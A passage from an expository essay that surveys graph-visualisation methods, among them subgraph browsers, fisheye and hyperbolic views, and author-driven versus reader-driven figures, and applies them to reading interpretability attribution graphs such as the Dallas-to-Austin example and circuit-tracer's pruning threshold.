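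*Juniper* (Nobre, Streit and Lex, 2019) describes a program that needs no overall layout. The program extracts a subgraph around a chosen node and draws it as an indented tree, with one node per row, beside a table of the nodes' attributes. Because a tree leaves out edges, the table has one column for the number of each node's edges missing from the drawing and another for its total in the full graph. With Westray as the root, Kirkwall and Papa Westray would be its children, and Edinburgh would be a child of Kirkwall. The tree would omit the route between Kirkwall and Papa Westray, but the table would list one hidden edge for each of them. The table would also list two edges for Edinburgh in the full graph, although only one is visible, so the user could see that the network continues.

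Juniper users can draw the hidden edges of a selected node, make another node the root, or add a small matrix that shows who is linked to a few well-connected nodes. Nobre and colleagues designed Juniper for questions about particular nodes and their neighbours, and they say it cannot give large-scale overviews. They demonstrate it through usage scenarios. For evidence on drawing graphs as trees, they cite a controlled study of TreePlus, an earlier browser by Lee and colleagues. TreePlus did better than an ordinary node-link diagram on most tasks, and most participants preferred it.

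### Getting out of the first neighbourhood

Even a user who knows that more nodes exist may never reach the important ones. *GUDIE* (Silva, Aparício et al., 2021) describes this problem among bank fraud analysts, who usually have less than five minutes per case. The analysts expand a node that looks interesting, delete the irrelevant nodes that appear, and repeat until they have enough context. They often cannot tell in advance which expansion will help. If a customer's purchases all look harmless, the analyst sees no reason to look further, even if one of the shops also served a known fraudster.

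Silva and colleagues' program makes these expansions automatically. It spreads interest scores through the network, much as van Ham and Perer's method does, so the fraudster behind the shop raises the shop's score and the program expands in that direction. It averages the scores a node receives instead of adding them, which keeps a large shop from seeming suspicious just because it has many customers. In two constructed examples, the program leaves out a large merchant with a fraud rate of 10 per cent but includes one with a rate of 40 per cent. Silva and colleagues give five such examples and describe tests with analysts as future work.

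A score based on what the user has already looked at could make matters worse by offering more of the same. Pienta and colleagues therefore rank hidden neighbours in two ways. For interest, their program compares the attributes found around a node with those of the nodes the user has visited, and favours a close match. For surprise, it compares them with those of the whole graph, and favours a large difference. In a network of 17,000 films, when a user who has viewed films such as *Pulp Fiction* selects *Blade Runner*, the most interesting neighbour is *L.A. Confidential* and the most surprising is *The Creation of the Humanoids*. *The Creation of the Humanoids* has less than a tenth of *L.A. Confidential*'s PageRank, a common measure of a node's importance in the whole graph, so a slider set by PageRank would hide it much sooner.

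Another of their case studies follows a student who starts with a well-known data-mining researcher and discovers the field of human-computer interaction through a surprising co-author, Duen Horng Chau, who also co-wrote the paper. Pienta and colleagues tested their program's speed and compared its rankings with standard measures of importance, but they did not measure whether surprising suggestions led users to explore more of the graph or understand it better.

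## Third view: enlarge the detail inside its surroundings

A program that expands outward from a search leaves most of the graph off the screen. Some designers prefer to keep the whole graph in view while making the part under study large enough to read. The screen has a fixed size, so they enlarge the graph around one point and shrink it everywhere else.

Sarkar and Brown argue in *Graphical Fisheye Views of Graphs* (1992) that enlarging the detail inside its surroundings keeps the overall structure, which zooming loses, and spares the reader from matching up two separate views. A separate detail view also cuts off what lies just beyond its border. In the Dallas graph, an edge from the Texas features might run off the side of the detail view. The reader would then have to find that edge in the miniature, follow it to its end, and move the detail view there. In a single distorted picture,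 the edge continues into a region where everything is smaller.

Schaffer, Zuo and colleagues compare fisheye views to eyesight in *Comparing Fisheye and Full-Zoom Techniques for Navigation of Hierarchically Clustered Networks*. People see detail only in a small region, but peripheral vision keeps them aware of the rest, and anyone who looks through a paper tube soon misses it. The comparison is imperfect because a fisheye view changes shape when the user looks at another part of the graph, while a room appears to keep its shape as someone looks around it.

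### The graphical fisheye

Furnas's degree-of-interest function only decides which nodes to draw. Sarkar and Brown's program also changes each node's position and size. It starts from a finished layout, in which the user picks a focus with the mouse. For each node, the program calculates x, the distance from the focus as a fraction of the distance from the focus to the edge of the screen. It then moves the node to a new distance:

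G(x) = (d + 1)x / (dx + 1)

The user sets d, the distortion factor. When d is 0, nothing moves. When d is larger, the focus and the screen edge stay where they are and everything between them moves outward. The slope of the function gives the magnification at each point:

G′(x) = (d + 1) / (dx + 1)²

With d = 3, the results are:

| Original distance from focus | New distance | Magnification at that point |
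|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Magnification falls to 1 a third of the way from the focus to the edge, and the program moves that point to two thirds of the way out. If the focus is at the centre of the screen, the middle ninth of the drawing expands to fill four ninths of the screen, and the rest of the drawing is squeezed into the remaining five ninths. Two nodes at 0.1 and 0.2 of the distance to the edge end up 0.19 apart, while two at 0.8 and 0.9, which started with the same gap, end up only 0.03 apart.

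The program applies the formula to horizontal and vertical distances separately. Horizontal and vertical edges therefore keep their direction, which suits diagrams of computer chips, but other parallel lines stop being parallel. Early users found the effect unnatural, especially on maps. In response, Sarkar and Brown made a second version that applies the formula to each point's straight-line distance from the focus without changing its direction, so a map looks as if it were stretched over a hemisphere.

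A node's size depends on its distance from the focus and on an importance score, and larger nodes show more detail. In Sarkar and Brown's example, a graph of 134 US cities with 338 edges, the score is the city's population. The user can also set a cutoff that removes unimportant nodes, combining distortion with the kind of selection Furnas proposed.

Distortion can also make edges cross that did not cross in the original layout, because the program moves only the two ends of each edge and draws a straight line between them. On Sarkar and Brown's map, this happens to the border between Washington and Idaho. In a graph, someone following a path can take a wrong turn at each false crossing. The program could avoid false crossings by moving many points along every edge, which would turn the edges into curves, but Sarkar and Brown warn that this may be too slow for a display that has to keep up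 with the mouse.

Sources disagree about whether fisheyes help with tangled edges. The web page *Fisheye Distortion* recommends them for telling crossing edges apart, because the lens distorts edges between distant nodes more than local ones. *Structure-aware Fisheye Views for Efficient Large Graph Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) says that traditional fisheyes often make paths and other structures in large graphs harder to read. Both may be right, since a lens can separate two lines where they cross and still make a long path hard to follow through the compressed region. The 2018 paper proposes a fisheye that tries to preserve the shapes of clusters outside the focus.

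### Room for a growing tree

Sarkar and Brown's method needs a good starting layout, which a large tree may not have. Suppose every node has three children. By the fifth level below the root, the tree has 364 nodes, 243 of them on that level. If a program draws each level as a ring around the root, with equal gaps between rings, the fifth ring is five times as long as the first but has to hold 81 times as many nodes.

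Lamping, Rao and Pirolli (1995), in *A Focus+Context Technique Based on Hyperbolic Geometry for Visualizing Large Hierarchies*, solve this by laying out the tree on a hyperbolic plane, a surface where parallel lines spread apart. A circle of radius r has a circumference of 2πr on a flat plane, but on a hyperbolic plane, using the standard unit of length, its circumference is 2π sinh r, which grows exponentially. With rings 1.1 units apart, the fifth ring is about 90 times as long as the first, so it has room for 81 times as many nodes.

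The program gives each node a wedge of the plane and places its children along an arc inside the wedge. Each child then gets its own wedge. Because lines on the plane diverge, a child's wedge can be about as wide as its parent's without overlapping its siblings' wedges.

A flat screen cannot show a hyperbolic plane directly, so the program maps it onto a disk. Lamping and colleagues use the Poincaré model, which draws the focus at the centre of the disk. If a point is at distance r from the focus on the plane, it appears tanh(r/2) of the way from the centre to the rim. When the root of the tree with the rings above is at the centre, its children are halfway to the rim, its grandchildren are 80 per cent of the way, and the next three levels are at 93, 98 and 99 per cent. The rim corresponds to infinite distance on the plane, so a tree of any size fits in the disk, though nodes near the rim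 soon become smaller than a pixel.

The Poincaré model preserves angles but turns straight lines into arcs. Lamping and colleagues also tried the Klein model, which keeps lines straight but distorts angles. In this example, it would place the children 80 per cent of the way to the rim and the grandchildren 98 per cent. They rejected the Klein model because it left almost no space for nodes more than a link or two from the focus.

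To change the focus, the user clicks a node to move it to the centre, or drags any point to a new position. The program slides the entire tree across the hyperbolic plane and maps it onto the disk again, without recomputing the layout. Nodes grow as they approach the centre and shrink as they move toward the rim. A series of moves that ends where it began will generally leave the tree rotated, so a user could return to a node and find its children pointing in another direction. Lamping and colleagues correct this by adding a rotation to each move, either to keep the root's edges pointing the same way or to make the children of the node in focus always fan out to one side, such as the right.

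Lamping and colleagues estimate that an ordinary tree browser can show 100 nodes in a 600-by-600-pixel window, while theirs can show 1,000. However, only about 50 of the 1,000 have room for a label of three or more letters, so the user can see the other 950 but can't identify them.

The technique also requires a tree. To test their browser on web pages, Lamping and colleagues first converted the network of links into a tree. A node in a tree can have only one parent, so the conversion has to leave out edges or repeat nodes. In the Dallas graph, "Austin" receives edges from both Texas and Dallas, so the program must drop one of those edges or draw "Austin" twice.

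Lamping and colleagues tested their hyperbolic browser with four people, who had to find particular pages in tree-shaped maps of websites. The participants were no faster with it than with an ordinary scrolling browser and needed about as many actions, but all four preferred the hyperbolic one. With so few participants, the test could have missed a real difference in speed. Lamping and colleagues also concede that a search box or an alphabetical list would usually suit the task better.

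### Repairing a telephone network

In a larger experiment, Schaffer and colleagues compared a fisheye display with a full-zoom display on a simulated telephone network of 154 nodes and 39 clusters. Twenty people from computer science departments had to find a broken line and then reroute the connection around it, once with each display. In the full-zoom display, an opened cluster filled the screen and hid its surroundings, except for the links into and out of it. In the fisheye display, the opened cluster grew while everything around it shrank but stayed visible.

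This fisheye enlarges whole clusters evenly instead of bending the picture around a point. The program uses a simple formula to give the opened clusters their share of the available width:

share = r + (1 − r)K

Here r is the fraction of the nodes' combined width that the opened clusters originally took up, and K sets the balance between detail and surroundings. In the experiment, K was 0.5, so a cluster with a tenth of the original width would get 55 per cent of the width once opened. If the user opened a second cluster of the same size, each would get 30 per cent.

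| Result | Fisheye | Full zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 102 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Average number of zooms | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Correct repairs | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The differences in time and zooms were statistically significant, but the difference in correct repairs was not. Most participants preferred the fisheye, though two found it cluttered and preferred the full zoom.

The fisheye helped mainly with rerouting. People found the broken line about equally well with either display, because the screen always showed which cluster contained it. To reroute the connection, they also had to know how nearby nodes were linked. With the full zoom, they lost track of their position and forgot which nodes they had checked. Some gave up on a short detour and planned a new route from the top of the hierarchy. A third of the correct repairs with the fisheye took close to the minimum number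 of operations, compared with none with the full zoom.

Distortion may not explain this result. Fisheye users could keep several clusters open at once, while full-zoom users could see inside only one. Seeing inside two clusters would help someone plan a detour between them, but two ordinary windows side by side might help just as much. Schaffer and colleagues did not examine how people used the option to open several clusters. The full-zoom display also had no overview, so the experiment is better evidence for keeping the surroundings visible than for distorting them.

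Jakobsen and Hornbæk's later work on computer programs fits this explanation. They tested a viewer that used degree of interest to hide blocks of code with little bearing on the user's current position, and so keep relevant code from elsewhere in view. Participants preferred the viewer to a plain listing and finished their tasks faster overall with it.

### The browse-off and the tests that followed

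The hyperbolic browser became better known in 1997, when six teams competed with different browsers at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The team using the hyperbolic browser won this "browse-off". But each browser had its own team, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to the browser and how much to its users. Controlled experiments up to that point had found no significant advantage for the hyperbolic browser.

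Pirolli, Card and Van Der Wege (2001) studied when the hyperbolic browser helps. They and later collaborators compared it with the standard Microsoft Windows file browser and tracked users' eye movements. The hyperbolic browser did well when the labels gave strong information scent and poorly when the scent was weak. For example, someone looking for tennis balls in a shop's catalogue gets strong scent from a branch called "Sports equipment" and almost none from one called "Other products".

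The eye movements suggest why. Users can pick the right branch near the centre and bring it into focus when scent is strong, but otherwise they have to search the crowded area near the rim. Pirolli and colleagues found that people searched dense areas less efficiently when scent was weak. The extra nodes on the screen, which are the browser's main advantage, then make the search harder. A graph with vague labels is therefore a poor candidate for this kind of display.

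In 2006, Nekrasovski and colleagues compared distortion with zooming on a large tree. Their distorting display was a "rubber sheet", on which the user stretches one region and the others compress to make room. They predicted that people would do better with the rubber sheet, but people were faster with ordinary panning and zooming. Schaffer and colleagues' results, which seem to contradict this, came from testing a different kind of zooming. Their full zoom moved people through a fixed set of clusters, one level at a time. Continuous panning and zooming is a stronger competitor to distortion because it lets people zoom out just far enough to recover their bearings.

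Distortion has done better on some narrow tasks. Gutwin and Skopik asked people to drag a cursor along a constrained path, and people were faster with all three fisheyes tested than with panning, zooming or an overview-plus-detail display. A fisheye suits this task because it enlarges the path under the cursor and keeps the rest in view. But dragging a cursor along a visible path mostly takes hand control, while tracing a route through a graph also requires choosing between branches and remembering the ones already tried.

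### One node in five places

When the focus moves in Sarkar and Brown's display, nearly everything else moves too. Suppose the screen is 1,000 pixels wide and a node's undistorted position is 600 pixels from the left. With d = 3, it appears in these places as the focus moves across the screen:

| Position of the focus | Where the node appears |
|---|---|
| 100 | 850 |
| 500 | 750 |
| 600 | 600 |
| 750 | 375 |
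| 900 | 300 |

A user who remembers a node on the right of the screen may later find it on the left. Distances are also unreliable, because the gap between two nodes depends on how close they are to the focus. Directions can change too. When the focus is at the centre of a square screen, a node 50 pixels to its right and 250 below it moves to 154 pixels right and 400 below, so the line from the focus to the node becomes noticeably less steep. Only the nodes' connections and order stay the same, so a node to the left of another in the original layout remains to its left at every setting.

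In many fisheye displays the focus follows the mouse, which also makes nodes hard to click. With the cursor at 500, the node in the table appears at 750. If the user moves the cursor to 750 to click it, the node shifts to 375, behind the cursor. In 2002, Gutwin made this moving-target problem less severe by reducing the distortion while the cursor moves quickly. Sarkar and Brown noticed that a node in their own program swells when the cursor enters it and, without careful programming, jerks away when the cursor leaves. In the hyperbolic browser, the picture stays still until the user clicks or drags, so the user can aim at a stationary node.

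### Landmarks and grid lines

In *Finding Things in Fisheyes*, Skopik and Gutwin (2003) studied how people remember locations when everything moves. They chose Sarkar and Brown's fisheye as an extreme case and set d to 0, 1, 3 or 5. The nodes in their graph were small pictures of web pages in various colours.

In the first study, 17 computer science students explored the graph and explained how they would remember particular nodes. When distortion was low, they mostly used colour as a landmark, for example by remembering that a node was next to a dark blue one, although Skopik and Gutwin had expected them to rely on screen position. At d = 5, nodes away from the focus were too small for their colours to show, and the most popular landmarks were distinctive shapes made by nodes and edges. Students still used screen position at this setting, but mainly to bring the right neighbourhood into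 focus before looking for something more specific.

The second study tested the memory of seven of these students. Each saw a still picture of the graph with one node outlined in red, then had to click the same node in a second picture with a different focus and no outline. Accuracy generally fell and response times rose as distortion increased, but results differed greatly between tasks. Distortion accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 18 per cent of the variation in time. The target's distance from a landmark accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 9 per cent in time.

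Two tasks at d = 3 show how large the differences could be, even though the focus moved about equally far in both. When the target was one step from a dark blue node, everyone found it, in 4.5 seconds on average. When the target was three steps from the nearest landmark, 42 per cent found it, in 13.6 seconds on average.

Skopik and Gutwin conclude that designers can protect users' memory by adding landmarks that survive distortion, such as nodes in contrasting colours. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. The hard target in that comparison was in a dense, uniform part of the graph that every student in the first study had expected to be difficult, so crowding may explain part of the difference. All three factors together, including how far the focus moved, accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in accuracy. These results come from seven people and one graph,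 so the weak effect of distortion does not show that distortion is harmless.

Grid lines can help users see how a fisheye has distorted the picture. In a 2002 experiment on distorted maps, Zanella, Carpendale and Rounding compared several visual aids and found that a simple grid worked best, while shading helped less. The grid starts out evenly spaced, so uneven spacing shows which parts the program has stretched or compressed. But on a dense node-link diagram, the grid would add lines to a picture that already has too many.

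Another solution is to keep everything in a fixed position. In 2006, Cockburn, Gutwin and Alexander tested a document browser with only two views, one for reading a page and one showing small pictures of all the pages, each always in the same place. People found pages faster with it than with the scrolling, zooming and overview-plus-detail displays in the experiment, especially when they returned to pages they had already seen. A graph browser could do the same by keeping one fixed layout and letting the user switch between the whole graph and a readable part of it. That would make it a zooming interface, and the user would again have to connect two separate views.

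## Fourth view: the author should choose what the reader sees

A slider, a search box or a fisheye lets the reader decide what to look at. Other designers would leave that decision to an author, who studies the graph and publishes a fixed figure of it.

### The case for a fixed figure

A figure's author has already done the searching. A specialist needs some time to find the route from Dallas to Austin among hundreds of features, and it makes little sense for every reader to repeat that work. A figure of a dozen nodes is also far smaller than the diagrams that Yoghourdjian and colleagues' participants had trouble following.

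A fixed figure gives people something definite to cite and dispute. If an author draws two paths to "Austin", a critic can say that a third is missing, and everyone can see which picture the critic means. When readers explore a network freely, two readers with different filter settings may be looking at different graphs without realising it, so a critic has to describe the settings first.

Readers of a static figure don't have to learn any controls, and the author doesn't have to build them. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) gives an idea of the work involved in building them. Conlen created Idyll, a language meant to reduce the code behind an interactive article. By his count, an article with 109 lines of text on a statistical method would still need 736 lines of other code in Idyll, and this would produce only one version, with graphics that change as the reader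 scrolls. His later language, Fidyll, needs 320 lines for the same article and also produces slides, a video and static pages.

Interactive figures also lose functionality outside the web. In the PDF of Conlen's dissertation, for example, readers can only look at the points in one figure. According to its caption, clicking any point in the interactive version plays a different bird's chirp.

The drawback of a fixed figure is that readers have to trust the author's choices. Suppose five features account for all the influence on "Austin" in an invented version of the Dallas graph. The author sorts them into two boxes, but a sceptic would sort them slightly differently.

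| Feature | Share of influence | Author's box | Sceptic's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas as a state | 25% | Texas | Texas |
| Texas politics | 20% | Texas | Texas |
| Cities in Texas | 15% | Texas | Dallas |
| Dallas | 25% | Dallas | Dallas |
| Dallas sports teams | 15% | Dallas | Dallas |
| **Total for the Texas box** | | **60%** | **45%** |

The author concludes that the model reaches "Austin" mainly through Texas, and the sceptic concludes the opposite. Both groupings are defensible, because a feature for cities in Texas relates to both Dallas and the state. The fixed figure shows only the author's grouping, so readers can't tell that the conclusion depends on how the author grouped one feature.

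### Letting the reader test the author

In *Explorable Explanations* (2011), the interface designer Bret Victor objects that ordinary text leaves readers to believe or disbelieve an author blindly, because they cannot try out their own questions. He proposes "reactive documents", in which readers can change the numbers in a text and see the consequences at once.

Victor's example is a California ballot proposition to add $18 to the annual car registration bill and spend the money on state parks. Cars subject to the charge would get into the parks free. In his version of the text, the reader can change the size of the charge, who pays it and who gets free admission, and the text recalculates the parks' budget and the number of visits. A reader who wonders why the charge is $18 can try $10 or $30.

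An author who publishes such a document has to disclose the model behind the argument. Victor accepts that dishonest authors will use bad models, but he thinks readers can then find the faults. He would also like both sides in a debate to publish models so readers can compare them.

Another of Victor's examples shows how a reader can find problems with an author's explanation. A textbook might illustrate a digital sound filter with graphs for two settings. Victor lets the reader try any setting and discover that some make the filter unstable, which the textbook author never mentioned. The reader can also see that the filter's peak does not line up with the frequency the formula gives, because the formula is only an approximation. Similarly, in an explorable version of the Dallas figure, the reader would move "Cities in Texas" to the other box and watch 60 per cent fall to 45.

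Victor thinks an explorable explanation should make sense to someone who never touches the controls, and that its author still has to guide the reader and raise the questions worth exploring. He complains that most interactive widgets drop people in a sandbox and leave them to work it out for themselves.

In a 2024 postscript, Victor says people now use the term for almost any article with interactive pictures. Nearly all of these articles are meant to teach, whereas he wanted arguments whose facts, assumptions and calculations readers could see and edit. A slider that shows how an algorithm behaves may help a student, but a sceptic needs to be able to change something the author's conclusion depends on.

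Even then, the reader can usually change only what the author has made adjustable. If the parks model ignored the weather, no setting of the controls would reveal the omission. Victor's early prototype, *Ten Brighter Ideas*, addressed this by letting readers edit the model's source code and follow links to the original data, though few readers will do so.

Readers can also get their checks wrong. In *meta tools for exploring explanations*, Udell (2012) checked a claim from *Ten Brighter Ideas* that installing one compact fluorescent bulb in every US household would save enough energy to replace a nuclear reactor. He concluded that each household would need 1,000 bulbs, and said he would wince if he was wrong. The next line, "Wince. (See comments.)", suggests that someone corrected him.

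A rough calculation supports the original claim. Suppose 115 million households each replace a 60-watt bulb with a 15-watt one and use it for four hours a day. The average saving is about 860 megawatts, and a large reactor produces about 1,000. If they use the bulb for only two hours a day, the saving is halved. Victor wants readers to be able to change assumptions like this, and Udell's experience is a reason to let them publish their results too.

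### Between a figure and a browser

Many designs combine an author's guidance with some freedom for the reader. Segel and Heer (2010), in *Narrative Visualization*, studied 58 examples, mostly from online journalism, and placed them on a scale from author-driven to reader-driven. A purely author-driven presentation, such as a film, has a fixed order, plenty of commentary and no interaction, while a purely reader-driven one, such as a data-analysis program, lets the reader interact freely, with no set order or commentary. They describe three common mixtures, which the table applies to the Dallas graph.

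| Structure | What the reader gets | Possible version for the Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|
| Martini glass | The author's account first, then free exploration | A text explains the route through Texas, then opens the full graph |
| Interactive slideshow | A series of slides, each with some room to explore | Each slide covers one step and lets the reader inspect its features |
| Drill-down story | A general theme and a choice of cases | A menu lists several prompts, each with its own explanation |

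The martini glass gets its name from the narrow stem, which stands for the author's single path, and the wide mouth, which stands for the reader's choices. It was the most common structure among the interactive examples.

A *New York Times* graphic about US budget forecasts combines the slideshow with the martini glass. The reader steps through past forecasts and learns that 80 per cent of the deficit forecasts were too optimistic. Halfway through, a slider appears on the time axis and moves along with the chart, so the reader sees what it does before being invited to use it. Segel and Heer call this a "tacit tutorial" and found that few designers used one. On the last slide, the reader can see how the current forecast changes under different economic assumptions, which is close to what Victor has in mind.

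Segel and Heer think data stories work best when readers can explore at a few points without straying far from the narrative. They based this view on an analysis of designs and left readers' experience to future research. A sceptic may also object to the martini glass structure, which puts the author's narrative before free exploration. Someone who has just read that the model goes through Texas will probably look for Texas first when the full graph opens, and may pay less attention to the edges that bypass it.

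### What readers do with the controls

In *Storytelling in Information Visualizations*, Boy, Détienne and Fekete (2015) tested whether adding an introductory story to an exploratory graphic makes people explore it more. They ran three field experiments on a popular news and opinion site and a visualization gallery, measuring engagement by clicks, hovers and time on the page. Contrary to their hypotheses, the stories did not seem to increase exploration.

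This result counts against one reason for using a martini glass structure, but readers may still have learned something from the stories, since clicks and hovers do not measure comprehension. *User Engagement in Visualization* (2026), a review of 243 articles, reports that narrative visualizations are generally engaging. Both findings can be true, because a reader can enjoy a whole story and then close the page.

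Readers often follow the path an author lays out even when they could leave it. *Expert exploranation for communicating scientific methods* (2024) describes an evaluation of interactive stories about methods in conflict research. Participants praised the interactive elements, but all of them went through the stories in the author's order by default.

Some people also prefer less interaction. In *Understanding the Impact of Spatial Immersion in Web Data Stories* (2024), 12 participants said they felt engaged when exploring a three-dimensional graphic with the mouse, and 14 enjoyed just watching the models and animations. Some found the static version clearer and easier to read, partly because it looked like an ordinary web article. These opinions don't show which version people understood best.

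The most detailed record of readers' behaviour comes from Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019), in *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web*. They recorded more than 50,000 visits to three interactive articles, on musical rhythm, guitar tuning and dimensionality reduction, a family of methods for arranging complex data on a flat picture. Conlen gives these figures for two of them:

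| Measure | *Beat Basics* (rhythm) | *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 10,000 | 7,055 |
| Median time, desktop | 86 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Median time, mobile | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Desktop readers who reached the end | 73% | 76% |

*Beat Basics* teaches the difference between two time signatures. Readers play each rhythm by moving the mouse over a wheel or a link in the text. On desktop computers, 85 per cent of readers played the rhythms, and the median number of interactions was 16. Readers typically switched between the two rhythms six times, which suggests they were comparing the two, as the author had hoped.

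The other article's controls were less successful. Its data are artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and a slider lets the reader change how the program arranges them. At least half of readers never used the slider. Only about 5 per cent alternated between moving it and inspecting the artworks, so few could have been checking how it affected particular works.

Buttons at the end of the article let readers compare three algorithms. Of the readers who reached the buttons, 59 per cent clicked one for another algorithm. The other 41 per cent reached the bottom of the page without reading all the content. Only about 15 per cent of readers used a button and then examined the picture it produced.

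The difference may be because readers of *Beat Basics* needed the controls to hear the rhythms at all, while readers of the other article could follow the main argument without them. But the articles also differed in subject and audience, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation. Many readers of both articles came from social media, where people tend to click on a link and leave quickly. Conlen and colleagues had no static versions for comparison and did not test what readers had learned.

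The logs are evidence against the hope that adding a slider will make most readers active. They are weaker evidence against Victor's case for letting readers test the author's argument, because a few careful readers are enough to do that, provided they can tell other readers what they find.

### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work internally, were early adopters of interactive articles. They published many of them in Distill, an online journal launched in 2017 for machine-learning research with interactive diagrams. Victor particularly recommends Distill in his postscript, though he includes it among the work that is mostly educational.

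In 2020, Distill began its Circuits thread, a series of articles about the inner workings of a neural network that classifies images. The opening article shows how a car detector in the network combines signals from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. The researchers selected these few parts from thousands, as the author of a fixed figure would, and linked to further material so that readers could examine individual parts.

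Distill's editors announced a hiatus in July 2021, initially for a year. They said running a journal created a lot of friction and had left its volunteers struggling with burnout. They also found it hard to judge articles impartially when they had spent much of their effort helping authors improve them. They had come to doubt that authors needed a journal when they could publish on their own websites.

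The work that goes into such articles was therefore part of the problem, but the editors still encouraged authors to keep using Distill's template and publish the results themselves. Anthropic's researchers did much the same with the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website they started in December 2021 for their work on language models. There they don't have to fit interactive diagrams into a conventional journal's format, but no journal's editors or reviewers have to approve a paper before it appears.

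### A simple diagram with the full graph behind it

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* on this site, together with Ameisen and colleagues' methods paper. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, including the Dallas example. Each main case, like the acronym example in the methods paper, has a simplified diagram that the researchers grouped by hand and a link to a much fuller interactive graph.

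This is close to the martini glass structure, in which the authors' explanation comes first and the graph is available afterwards. The two versions let a sceptical reader check different things.

| Question | In the simplified diagram | In the interactive graph |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label on a group fit its features? | Yes, by hovering over the group | Yes, by opening each feature |
| Did the authors leave out an important route? | No | Yes, unless the program had already pruned it |
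| Would another grouping suggest a different story? | No | Yes, by building other groups |
| Does the model really use this route? | No, though the paper reports experiments on it | No |
| Is this prompt typical? | No | No |

The simplified diagram is easier to discuss because everyone starts from the same few boxes. A critic who doubts one of them can look for evidence in the interactive graph. This is much better than a printed figure, but it falls short of what Victor wanted because the text doesn't change when a reader moves a feature from one group to another. The reader has to work out whether the paper's conclusion still holds.

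Outsiders can examine the graph that led to an experiment, but they have to trust the reported result. To test the route through Texas, the researchers replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". Outsiders cannot repeat this on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model's internal workings.

The authors also still choose the examples. They say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Readers can explore the published successes in great detail but cannot look through the other three quarters.

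## How a circuit-graph browser works

Outsiders can run the California test on smaller models whose internal workings are public. In May 2025, Anthropic released code for making attribution graphs of such models, and Neuronpedia hosts a browser for reading them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says users can trace a model's steps, annotate and share the graph, and test a hypothesis by changing features. It adds that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps.

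The code needs a model and a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model using features, most of which are inactive at any moment. The features in the graph belong to the transcoder. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder fails to imitate.

### Generating the Dallas graph

To make a graph on Neuronpedia, the user clicks "+ New Graph", types a prompt such as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and clicks "Generate Graph". The graph appears a few seconds later, according to Neuronpedia's Lin (2025) in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. In June 2025, the website could generate graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

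*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that generates the graph. The program first selects the next words to explain, taking the ten most likely, or fewer if a smaller set already covers 95 per cent of the probability. For the Dallas prompt, Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of 44 per cent and the next most likely word, "not", 8 per cent.

The program then works backward from these words and calculates the direct effect of each earlier node on the nodes it feeds. Longer prompts activate more features, so the program can limit how many it processes. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, gives a default limit of 7,500. Ameisen and colleagues describe choosing which features to process by repeatedly picking the most influential nodes found so far and computing their inputs. Van Ham and Perer's program grows a subgraph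 from one node in much the same way.

The browser has four panes. The largest shows the whole graph, with the prompt at the bottom and the predicted words at the top. Another lists the strongest inputs and outputs of the selected node. A third shows what a selected feature responds to. The fourth holds the nodes the user decides to keep.

### What the pruning threshold does

The user sets a pruning threshold before reading the graph. Lowering it leaves fewer nodes on the screen. The program decides which nodes to keep by scoring each one's influence on the output along every path, direct or indirect. Ameisen and colleagues give the full calculation in an appendix.

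The program divides the absolute value of each edge weight into a node by the sum of those absolute values, so that the shares add up to 1. If feature a adds 3.5 to the output and feature b subtracts 1.5, a gets a share of 0.7 and b a share of 0.3. A feature that suppresses the output therefore counts as much as one that promotes it equally strongly.

These shares form a matrix, A, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying A by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The program needs the sum of all of these:

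B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The program can compute the whole sum with one matrix inversion by using the form on the right. The output's row in B lists the influence of every node on the output. If the graph covers several possible next words, the program averages their rows, weighted by each word's probability.

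For example, suppose the output takes 0.7 of its input from feature a and 0.3 from feature b. Feature a takes 0.9 of its input from a word in the prompt and 0.1 from an error node. Feature b takes all its input from the same word. No path has more than two steps, so B is A + A².

| Node | Calculation | Influence | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.0 | 0.93 | 46.5% |
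| Feature a | 0.7 | 0.70 | 81.5% |
| Feature b | 0.3 | 0.30 | 96.5% |
| Error node | 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.07 | 100% |

The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them until their running share reaches the threshold, which is 0.8 by default. The word and feature a are enough to reach it, so the program drops feature b and the error node. (Taken literally, the pseudocode in the appendix stops just before the threshold and would drop a as well. But Ameisen and colleagues describe the surviving nodes as responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence, which fits keeping a.)

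Only the path from the word through a to the output remains. Suppose the word is "Dallas", a is a Texas feature, and b is a feature that leads straight from Dallas to Austin. A reader of the pruned graph would conclude that the model gets to Austin through Texas. The screen would not show that 30 per cent of the output's input comes from another path, or that a tenth of the Texas feature's input is unexplained.

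The influences in the table add up to 2 because the program counts a path again at each node along it. Feature b therefore makes up only 15 per cent of the total, although it supplies 30 per cent of the output's direct input. For the same reason, the 0.8 setting does not mean that the graph explains 80 per cent of the answer.

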